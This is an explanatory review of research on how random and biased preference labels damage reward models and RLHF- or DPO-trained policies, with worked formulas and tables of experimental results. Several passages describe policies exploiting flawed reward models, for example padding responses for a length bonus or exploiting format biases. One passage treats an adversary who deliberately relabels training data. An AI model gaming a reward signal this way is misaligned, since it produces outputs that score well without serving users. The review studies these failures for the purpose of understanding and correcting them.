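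Im and Li cite estimates that 25% to 30% of HH-RLHF is noise. If that is right, an experiment that reverses 30% of the labels trains the reward model on data in which 40% to 42% are wrong. A model that still ranks most pairs correctly has therefore withstood more error than the 30% figure suggests. The breaking point is still reached when the experimenter reverses half of the labels, because that makes 50% of them wrong whatever the share at the start.

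Wrong labels in the test set distort the results too. If a share t of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − 2t)(true accuracy − 1/2)

With a quarter of the test labels wrong, a perfect reward model would score 75%. A fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% would show up as a fall from 70% to 65%, half the real drop. Wrong test labels also make models look less accurate than they are. Wu's smaller model scored a little over 61% on HH-RLHF after he swapped 30% of the training labels. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, its true accuracy was about 72%.

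This correction works only if the mistakes in the test labels are unrelated to the model's own, so it fails when the same biased annotators label both the training and test sets.

### Errors that depend on the pair

So far we have assumed that every label has the same chance of being wrong. In reality, people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, but a mild form of this pattern does little harm to the ranking. Im and Li simulate it by dividing the true margin by a constant before drawing each label, as do Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Dividing by 2 turns the egg recipes' margin of 1.39 into 0.69 and the 80–20 split into 67–33. All margins shrink in proportion, so they still add up and no ranking reverses. The errors are also most common between responses of similar quality, where a wrong ranking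 does the least harm.

However, random mistakes increase the number of labels needed more for some pairs than for others. An average flip rate of 20% could consist of 5% on an easy half of the pairs and 35% on a hard half. The easy half then needs 1.2 times as many labels as it would without errors, and the hard half 11 times as many. Hard pairs already needed more labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that a reward model is sure to rank a pair correctly only if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin, which leaves almost no room for error on close pairs.

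An average error rate can also hide a bias that annotators share, which can make most of them wrong on the same pairs. Suppose that 30% of pairs contain a fluent but false answer that fools annotators 60% of the time, and that they err on only 3% of the rest. The flip rate of the whole dataset is again 20%, which looks harmless, but the majority is wrong on the 30% of pairs with a false answer, and more labels on those pairs only strengthen the model's preference for it.

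Im and Li expect their guarantee to carry over to uneven error rates, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems safe only if the high rates don't cluster on one kind of pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this problem by fitting a second model that predicts how likely each label is to be flipped. In theory, the reward model then learns what it would have learned from clean labels. But the proof that the second model converges quickly assumes that training starts from an accurate reward model, which developers with bad labels don't have.

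The guarantees are much weaker if the errors can follow any pattern. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and relabels a share α of it. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that collecting more labels doesn't reduce. This term grows with √α, or with α when the data cover all the relevant features well. If 30% of labels flip at random before the adversary acts, the term is 2.5 times as large, probably because the random flips weaken the honest labels but not the adversary's.

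Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reward despite arbitrary errors if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 among 10,000 labels to 1,000 among a million. An error rate that stays at 1% as the dataset grows falls outside the proof, although random flips at that rate would do little harm.

### Too few labels, or too many passes over them

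Random mistakes cancel out only when there are several labels for the same pair. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison, even if nobody is careless. If it wins, nothing in the data contradicts the result. The training loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises, so the fitted margin grows without limit, and a policy that maximises the score picks an option whose true reward is 0. A flip rate of 30% would raise the chance of this from 27% to 41%. The large total number of labels doesn't prevent it, because 1,000 of the 1,001 are for a different pair.

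Real preference datasets consist largely of pairs that one person judged once. A reward model usually avoids learning the wrong labels because it has to fit all the labels with the same parameters, but a large model trained for long enough can memorize individual labels. On the first pass through the data, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh a wrong one. If training repeats the data, the wrong label still produces a larger gradient than the correct ones, and the model can fit it by using some peculiarity of that pair.

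Developers are therefore wary of training a reward model on the same data more than once. Zhu and colleagues note that the reward model for InstructGPT could get worse on test data after a single pass over the training data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on the second pass over the same data, which Cohere attributes to memorisation.

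*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured how training on a preference pair changes a reward model's prediction for that pair. For each of two datasets, the researchers trained a reward model with a billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. They then compared the probability the model gave to the human choice with and without the pair in training. For most pairs, the model favoured the human choice either way, and large differences were rare. In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 chatbots, the reward models had learned which chatbots people tended to like and had memorised the cases in which someone chose against that pattern. A wrong label often looks like one of these exceptions, though the study involved no artificial errors.

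Memorisation also makes a dataset look cleaner than it is. A reward model reproduces some of the wrong labels in its own training data because it has learned them, so a flip rate estimated on that data comes out too low. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate from preference data by fitting ε in the formula for q together with the reward. To avoid the underestimate, it splits the comparisons into five parts and estimates the rate only on parts that the reward model has not trained on.

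## How much random label flipping have reward models withstood in experiments?

Random flips leave the majority label on each pair unchanged until half of the labels are wrong, provided there are enough labels. To test whether real datasets have enough, researchers flip a random share of the labels, train a reward model on the result, and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

### Where the figure of 30% to 40% comes from

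Shen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that randomly flipping labels leaves a reward model's performance unaffected until the flips reach 30% to 40% of the labels. They used four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and PKU-SafeRLHF). They built reward models from four language models, all small by today's standards: OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with 1 billion, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion each. Meta had already trained the chat version with RLHF.

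At a flip rate of 30%, the models kept these shares of their peak accuracy:

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, base | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, chat | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These are losses of 5% to 21%, so "unaffected" is too strong. The percentages also make the damage look smaller than it was, because a coin toss already scores 50%. A reward model that falls from 70% accuracy to 60% keeps 86% of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over a coin toss. If a model's peak is P and it keeps a share k of that peak, then

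share of the advantage kept = (kP − 50%) / (P − 50%)

The paper shows the peaks only in graphs, so the next table gives the formula's results for a range of possible peaks, using the lowest and highest values of k from the table above.

| Peak accuracy | Advantage kept if k = 78.9% | Advantage kept if k = 95.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 80% |
| 70% | 26% | 84% |
| 75% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% | 44% | 88% |

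On HH-RLHF, where accuracy tends to be low, the base version of Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy. If that peak was 70%, the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. On UltraFeedback and LMSYS, peaks between 70% and 80% would mean that the four models lost between 12% and 27% of their advantage.

Larger models were not consistently more tolerant of flipped labels. The base version of Llama 2 kept less of its performance than either of the smaller models on every dataset. The chat version kept the most of any model on HH-RLHF, but it had already been trained on part of that dataset, so it may have learned from the unflipped labels.

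Reward models tolerate random flipping partly because many datasets contain more labels than the models need. A reward model learns about as much from a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped as from a clean one 16% of that size. When Shen and colleagues trained on fractions of each dataset, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach more than 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, while reaching that level on PKU-SafeRLHF took at least half of the data.

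With flipped labels, the four models kept an average of 88% of their accuracy on HH-RLHF and 91% on PKU-SafeRLHF. If spare labels were the whole explanation, the models should have kept more on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suspected that HH-RLHF may have had more errors to begin with, because models trained on it lost confidence sooner as flips increased.

They also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat and safety barely changed until 40% of the training labels were wrong. Most of the models did so poorly on difficult chat and reasoning, even with clean labels, that those results don't show how flipping labels affected accuracy.

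### Margins shrink long before accuracy falls

Wu used only HH-RLHF but measured more than accuracy. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Each run made one pass through the 160,800 training pairs. He ran every setting with five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger, and tested the trained models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

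The smaller model fell to chance when half of the labels were wrong. The 17.4 points it lost there were therefore its whole advantage over a coin toss, which puts its peak at about 67% and the other losses in proportion:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

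The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. At a flip rate of 16.3%, the smaller model's margin had halved, while the model had lost only about a tenth of its advantage in accuracy.

The larger model's halfway point, 32.6%, is less certain because Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve he fitted to the margins. In theory, the halfway point can't exceed 25% for a model that fits its labels exactly, because flipping 25% of the labels halves the preferred response's lead on every pair, which reduces the margin by at least half. The estimate may be higher because one training pass was too short for the larger model's margins to reach their full size, even on the original labels.

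Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, the corrupted model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5.2% went from wrong to right. With 30% swapped, the corrupted and clean models disagreed on 20.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably unrelated to the flips, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical rankings.

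Flipping labels mostly made the model less confident. When trained on the original labels, it ranked 39% of test pairs correctly with high confidence. That share fell to almost nothing at a flip rate of 50%, but the share of confident mistakes did not grow.

The models' reliance on length also grew at low flip rates. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.22 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and to 0.29 at 30%. The 0.39 at 50% is a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. By the usual measure, the correlation at 50% dropped back to 0.15. A reward model trained on uninformative labels therefore tends to rank longer responses higher rather than score at random, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to write longer responses.

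### Why ordinary evaluation misses this

Most developers check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, and a drop of 0.9 points would worry few of them. Wu could detect the damage by comparing corrupted models with clean ones, but a developer whose annotators guess has no clean model to compare against. With five models of each kind, a statistical test detected a flip rate of 10%. With one of each, a simpler test that compares two models' mistakes on the same pairs detected a 10% flip rate in 64% of cases and a 20% rate in all cases.

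The developer probably has no clean test set either. Wu didn't flip his test labels, but in a real project the same annotators would usually label the test pairs. If 30% of those labels were wrong too, the smaller model's accuracy of about 63% would appear to be 55%. Without the 67% scored by a model trained on clean labels for comparison, the developer can't tell whether the annotators were careless or the pairs were hard to judge.

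Average margins are also hard to interpret alone. They vary with the model, the dataset and the length of training, so we can't treat a small margin as a warning unless we know how large it should have been.

### Random answers on a graded scale

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, came closer to imitating careless annotators. They used HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate each pair on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (much better). They replaced a share of these ratings with levels picked at random, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a reward model. Their training loss uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

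A careless annotator would rate at random, so the randomised share of ratings equals the share of careless annotators if everyone rates equally many pairs. The flip rate is lower because some random ratings still favour the right response. When one response really is better, three of the seven levels favour it, three favour the other and one is a tie. Randomising 25% of the ratings therefore reverses 10.7% of all ratings and turns another 3.6% into ties. Counting a tie as half an error, since it favours neither response, gives an equivalent flip rate of 12.5%.

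| Ratings randomised | Reversed | Turned into ties | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench score | Share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 25% | 0.757 | 25% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 35% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50% | 0.532 | 91% |

With half of its annotators guessing, this reward model would have kept about three quarters of its advantage over a coin toss. Its losses grow at roughly the same pace as in Wu's experiment, even though the model, dataset, training loss and test all differ. In both experiments, performance declines steadily from the first flipped labels, then collapses somewhere between 30% and 50% flipped.

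Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% of the ratings randomised matched the clean baseline, although it was almost four points lower. In their other experiment, they moved 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the ratings up or down by one level, and the scores were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846 respectively. The model trained on entirely shifted ratings did best, so differences of three or four points may be partly luck.

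The shifts did little harm because moving a rating by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse the preference. Annotators who misjudge only how much better a response is do far less damage than those who guess which one is better.

The average score also hides large differences between subjects. With half of the ratings randomised, the safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while difficult chat fell from 0.728 to 0.636. The reasoning score fell to 0.619, but as the ratings got worse it rose to 0.724 and then fell to 0.668 when all of them were random. That last score can't reflect anything the annotators knew. It may have come from quirks of the test pairs, such as a difference in style between right and wrong solutions.

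### Newer models and other designs

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, repeated the flipping experiment with reward models built on Qwen3, a more recent family of language models. Even with the newer base model, flipping 10% of labels lowered the best RewardBench score of their standard Bradley-Terry model, flipping 20% lowered it further, and at 50% the model did no better than chance.

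The results were different for Jian and colleagues' own design, a generative reward model that writes out criteria for a prompt, judges the response in words and then rates it. The model's best score was higher with 10% or 20% of labels flipped than with clean labels. They suggest that mild noise stopped the model from settling on shortcuts. With 50% flipped, its score dropped and then partly recovered during training.

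The recovery can't come from the labels, because flipping 50% of them leaves no information about which response is better. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to a ranking ability that the model acquired earlier, when it learned to write judgments. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 78.1% on RewardBench without training as a reward model. Bad preference labels do less harm to a model that can already judge responses, but training can still destroy that ability. Another generative design, which compares two responses directly, collapsed when 50% of the labels were flipped.

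*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noise on a larger dataset. It drew 300,000 labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs received more wrong labels than clear ones, and 33.6% of all labels were wrong. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared in models of several sizes, although the fit was looser than without noise. The theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that random errors mainly raise the number of labels a developer must buy.

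### What happens to the policy

Users care less about a reward model's accuracy than about the policy's responses. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how preference noise affects a 770-million-parameter policy trained with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests for help from the HH-RLHF dataset.

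The researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as correct. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the large reward model, then added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They used the same model to measure how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the policy it had started from. The flip rate is exact because the original labels are correct by definition, but one model's scores alone determine which response counts as better.

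Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat its starting version more than half of the time at a 45% flip rate, but at 50%, where the labels are pure noise, it lost more often than it won.

This shape follows from how quickly flipped labels reduce a dataset's value. With 30% of its labels flipped, a dataset is as useful as a clean one 16% of its size. At 40% the figure is 4%, and at 50% it is zero. A dataset with many more labels than training requires can therefore lose most of its value before the policy gets much worse, but by then it has almost no value left.

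Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flips at a constant rate, errors that become more likely as the two responses' scores get closer, and errors from a judge whose scores contain random noise. All three did similar harm at the same flip rate. But in each case, the simulated annotator was more likely to be right than wrong on every pair as long as the flip rate was below 50%.

They also warn that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy, which would place many projects near the steep part of the curve. That range comes from studies of how often annotators, reward models and AI judges disagree with a reference such as an expert's choice. Some of these disagreements are differences in taste, so the true error rates are probably lower.

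Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by DPO on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared it with a policy trained the same way on unflipped labels, which is a harder opponent than the starting policy. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the two policies' responses to 2,000 prompts.

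| Flip rate | Win rate against the policy trained on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Each average comes from three training runs that differed by only one or two points, so even the loss with 10% of labels flipped is unlikely to be chance. At 30%, the policy trained on flipped labels lost almost two comparisons for every one it won.

UltraFeedback was one of the two most tolerant datasets in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where reward models kept 93% to 95% of their accuracy at the same flip rate. The contrast shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to a policy, though the experiments differ in other ways. Luo and colleagues used fewer pairs than were in any of Shen and colleagues' datasets, and trained on them twice, which gives a model a chance to memorise wrong labels.

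*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports results for SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the policy being trained to a starting policy. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% lowered SimPO's average win rate on three benchmark measures from 24.9% to 23.1%. That is a relative loss of 7%, close to the 9% that Luo and colleagues' policy lost over the same range. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports faster declines for both DPO and SimPO, but in its experiments the chance of a flip depended on features of each pair, such as length.

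### Rising scores without better responses

In Wu's best-of-N test, each corrupted model chose responses, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored them. Smaller margins don't affect best-of-N, so any loss in this test must come from the corrupted models ranking responses in the wrong order.

When the reward model selecting responses had also been trained only on original labels, choosing among up to 64 responses raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%. But at every flip rate, the selecting model's own scores for the responses it chose kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer tracking those scores during selection would therefore see steady improvement even if half the labels had been flipped.

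The clean reward model is an imperfect measure of response quality. If it is the smaller of Wu's two models, it matches people's choices on only about two thirds of pairs. It was also trained on the same labels as the model behind the 0.335, so that figure may partly reflect shared mistakes. Wu did not test reinforcement learning, in which a policy can move step by step toward responses that the corrupted model overrates. He expects greater damage there.

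### Why the thresholds differ

Much of the spread in these results comes from the choice of measure. Wu's smaller model had lost half of its margin at a flip rate of 16%, but it didn't lose half of its advantage in accuracy until the rate was between 30% and 50%. A policy shows a clear loss at 10% when it is compared with one trained on clean labels, but a policy compared with its own starting version still wins at 45%.

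Errors already in the data also shift the threshold. Wu takes the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF to imply that 10% to 15% of its labels were wrong before he swapped any. A simple formula that assumes both groups err equally often gives 25%. If the initial error rate was between 10% and 25%, his smaller model's margin had halved when 23% to 33% of all labels were wrong, and his larger model's margin had halved when 36% to 41% were wrong.

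Errors already in a dataset leave it fewer spare labels to offset random flips. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, a dataset needs four times as many labels as a clean one. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels raises that to 25 times, compared with 6.25 times for a dataset that started clean, like the one Gao and colleagues built. The same flips will therefore do more damage to the first dataset, even though the reported flip rate is the same.

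The evidence on model size is mixed. Wu's larger model kept its margin longer, but in Shen and colleagues' experiment the base version of Llama 2 did worse than much smaller models. None of the reward models with a reported result above has more than 8 billion parameters. Wu says production models have from 7 billion to more than 70 billion, and warns that larger ones may also learn subtler surface cues that make the damage harder to see.

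More evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a related method in which a program checks the policy's answers to mathematics or coding problems. Experimenters can flip the program's correct/incorrect labels much as they flip preference labels, but the policy then learns directly from the wrong labels, without a reward model to average out the errors.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a noise rate of 40%, the smaller model initially had the higher peak score, 0.804 against 0.769. After more runs, the larger model's average rose to about 0.817 and the order reversed. The paper therefore leaves open whether either size is more robust. Many of the experiments on preference labels used one to five runs per setting, so a small difference between two of their models could also disappear with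 more runs.

A model's family may matter more than its size. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

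The review also shows that the effect of flipping depends heavily on what the experimenter flips. In this kind of training, a policy answers each question several times and learns from the differences between its answers. When all the rewards were reversed for up to 15% of questions, the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although fewer rewards were wrong. The training settings matter too. In one set of experiments without a common limit on the size of each update, flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, and restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

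*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the annotations were incorrect. But even with every annotation incorrect, accuracy on the same mathematics problems was only 8.6% below the clean baseline. If each incorrect annotation had reversed a reward, the policy would have learned to prefer wrong answers and done much worse. More often, an incorrect reference answer only withholds the reward from a right answer, so a given percentage of incorrect annotations corrupts the training signal less than the same percentage of flipped preference labels.

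The damage also depends on which labels are flipped. Most of the preference experiments flipped labels evenly across easy and hard pairs, but Wu found that flipping 30% of the labels did far more damage when he chose the closest pairs, because the wrong response then had the majority on all of them.

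## Why does a bias that annotators share do more damage?

Random label flips imitate careless annotators fairly well, but biased annotators all err in the same direction. Suppose honest annotators pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, and the better response is the shorter one in half of the pairs. In one dataset, 40% of annotators choose at random, while in another, 40% always pick the longer response.

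| | 40% choose at random | 40% always pick the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the worse response | 35% | 35% |
| Labels for the better response when it is shorter | 65% | 45% |
| Labels for the better response when it is longer | 65% | 85% |
| Pairs on which the majority is right, given enough labels | All | Half |
| How often two annotators agree | 54.5% | 62.5% |

Both datasets have the same number of unreliable annotators and the same number of wrong labels. A reward model trained on the first can still learn to rank every pair correctly if it has enough labels, but one trained on the second learns the wrong ranking whenever the better response is shorter.

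The second dataset also looks healthier. If everyone were honest, two annotators would agree 62.5% of the time, and the length-biased annotators happen to leave that rate unchanged. Guessers lower it, so a developer who monitors agreement would notice them but miss the length-biased annotators, who do more harm.

### The tipping point

Let b be the share of annotators who always pick the longer response, and p the chance that an honest annotator picks the better, shorter one. Only honest annotators ever choose the shorter response, so it receives a share (1 − b)p of the labels. The majority turns wrong when that share drops below one half:

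(1 − b)p < 1/2, or equivalently b > 1 − 1/(2p)

| Honest annotators who pick the better, shorter response (p) | Biased annotators needed to turn the majority wrong (b) |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 44% |
| 75% | More than 33% |
| 60% | More than 17% |
| 50% (equally good responses) | Any at all |

Annotators who invert every label must make up half of the workforce to do this, whatever p is. On pairs where the better response is shorter, annotators who always pick the longer one are therefore more damaging than inverters. An inverter who misjudges a pair chooses the better response by accident, but a length-biased annotator never chooses it on these pairs.

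No single share of biased annotators flips the majority preference on every pair, because honest annotators agree more on some pairs than on others. The most closely split pairs flip first. If 10% of annotators always pick the longer response, the majority is wrong wherever fewer than 56% of honest annotators prefer the better, shorter one. That cutoff rises to 62.5% when 20% of annotators are biased, and to 71% when 30% are. The simplest estimate from HH-RLHF's agreement rate is that annotators are right about 75% of the time. At that rate, the majority on a typical pair in that dataset would flip once about a third of annotators always picked the longer response.

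The learned scores shift well before any majority changes. The next table shows the margins a reward model would learn at p = 75% if it fitted the labels exactly. The last column shows the bonus the model gives a response for being longer, which is half the difference between the two margins.

| Biased annotators | Margin when the better response is shorter | Margin when the better response is longer | Bonus for length |
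|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.73 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 1.73 | 0.97 |

With 20% of annotators biased, the model still ranks all of these pairs correctly. But it has learned to add about half a point for length, which a policy can gain by padding its responses.

A mild bias in everyone can have the same effect as an extreme bias in a minority. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each annotator as adding a personal bonus to the score of any response with a certain feature. If every annotator adds one point for length, the longer response wins unless more than 73% of unbiased people would prefer the shorter one. When 75% of unbiased people would prefer the shorter response, the majority tips toward the longer one if every annotator adds 1.10 points for length, or if a third of annotators always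 pick the longer response.

### Why more labels don't help

When a shared bias puts most labels on the worse response, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 40% of annotators always pick the longer response and the rest pick the better one with probability p = 75%, a better but shorter response gets 45% of the labels on average. The majority of five labels is then right 41% of the time, the majority of 101 about 16%, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1%, because a larger sample is less likely to favor the better response by chance.

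Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a general version of this for training that mixes a few trusted human labels with many labels from a language model. If all the labels come from the biased source, the expected squared error in each training step is

B² + σ²/N

where N is the number of labels in the step, σ² measures how much the examples vary, and B is the gap between the average step that biased labels produce and the one that correct labels would produce. Doubling N halves the second term and leaves B² as it was. Random mistakes add to the variation, so their cost shrinks as N grows.

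Recording who gave each label solves only part of the problem. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if annotators have enough comparisons in common, their votes can reveal how their biases differ, but not the average bias. Suppose one annotator seems to add 1.5 points for length and another 0.5. The same votes would result if their biases were 1.0 and 0 and length were really worth half a point, or if their biases were 0.5 and −0.5 and length were worth a full point. More votes from the same annotators can't settle which explanation is true.

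Someone therefore has to decide how much a response's length should count, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision. Their correction requires developers to name the feature in advance and choose how often the trained policy should show it. Some questions need a long answer, so not all of the preference for length is bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

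### Biases in real preference data

Length is the best-documented shared bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, annotators in several separate data-collection projects tended to choose the longer response, and reward models have favoured length regardless of quality since RLHF was first used on language models.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared leanings in preference labels with the preferences of the resulting reward models. They examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list format, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

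The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. A lean of 54.4% toward jargon in the labels would be easy to overlook, but the models trained on those labels had a preference for jargon that people did not share.

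The comparison doesn't prove that the labels caused the whole preference, since the researchers did not vary the labels and retrain the models from scratch. A skew in the labels is also not always an error. People liked lists too, so models and people disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting.

Replacing people with language models can introduce a stronger shared bias. In the same study, people chose the flattering version of a response about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. If a developer uses one such model for every label, the same bias affects the whole dataset.

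Very few biased labels may be enough to bias a reward model when the rest of the data contain little evidence about a feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added less than 1% biased data to a preference dataset without format biases. The reward models developed substantial biases toward certain formats, which policies then exploited in training. The tipping point depends on the share of biased labels among pairs that differ in format, and 1% of all labels can be a large share of those, which probably explains the result.

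### Strain as a possible source of shared error

Working conditions might also give annotators a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained strain, for example after repeated exposure to accounts of violence or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Ordinary tiredness would probably make people careless, and random errors partly cancel. A state that moves many people toward the same kind of response would shift the labels in a way that doesn't cancel.

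If a fraction f of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response by δ, that response's overall share of labels rises by f × δ. In one of the paper's examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points. An even split between two responses becomes 53–47, and the learned margin moves from 0 to 0.12.

People who work for the same company on the same schedule may also shift together. Their labels are then no longer independent, which makes the average shift harder to measure but no larger. With groups of 200 annotators and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

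Nobody has tested this on preference annotators. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the numbers above are illustrations. A company with timestamps and annotator identities could check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If preferences stay stable once it controls for topic, model version and instruction changes, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

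### Does the type of error matter, or only the rate?

Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. In his HH-RLHF experiment, he swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. He then counted how many test pairs the 86-million-parameter model ranked differently from a version trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs ranked differently |
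|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
| 30%, on the pairs with the largest margins | 23% |
| 30%, on the pairs with the smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

Swapping the closest pairs did almost as much damage as labeling the whole dataset at random. It nearly destroyed the signal in the 2-billion-parameter model too, while swapping the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact in both models.

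In contrast, Gao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the noise rate matters but the type of noise does not, even though two of the three types they tested produced errors more often on close pairs.

The most convincing explanation is that the errors Gao and colleagues simulated could at worst make the label on a close pair random, while Wu reversed every label in the group he targeted. One of their simulated judges misjudged the quality of individual responses, but its errors came from the same distribution for every response. A judge biased toward length would overrate long responses on average, and they didn't test one. Their finding therefore applies to different kinds of random error and is little evidence about bias.

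This can't fully explain Wu's result, because swapping the clearest pairs also makes every label in the group wrong, and that did little more damage than random swaps. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. The training loss only partly supports this. A correct label does affect training more when the pair is close, but a wrong label affects it most when the pair is clear, so swapping the clear pairs should have done more damage.

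Wu's measure may account for some of the gap. A small change in scores can reverse the ranking of two similar responses, whereas a clear pair needs a larger change, so many test pairs that resemble the swapped close pairs may change order. But this doesn't explain why the average margin also fell almost to zero. Wu does not say which model's margins he used to sort the pairs, so the difference between 40% and 23% needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

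The two studies also used different tests, and Gao and colleagues' test, a comparison with the starting policy, is easy to pass. Errors already present in HH-RLHF probably don't explain Wu's result. If annotators had already mislabelled 40% of the closest pairs and 5% of the clearest, swapping all the labels would leave 60% of the closest pairs and 95% of the clearest wrong.

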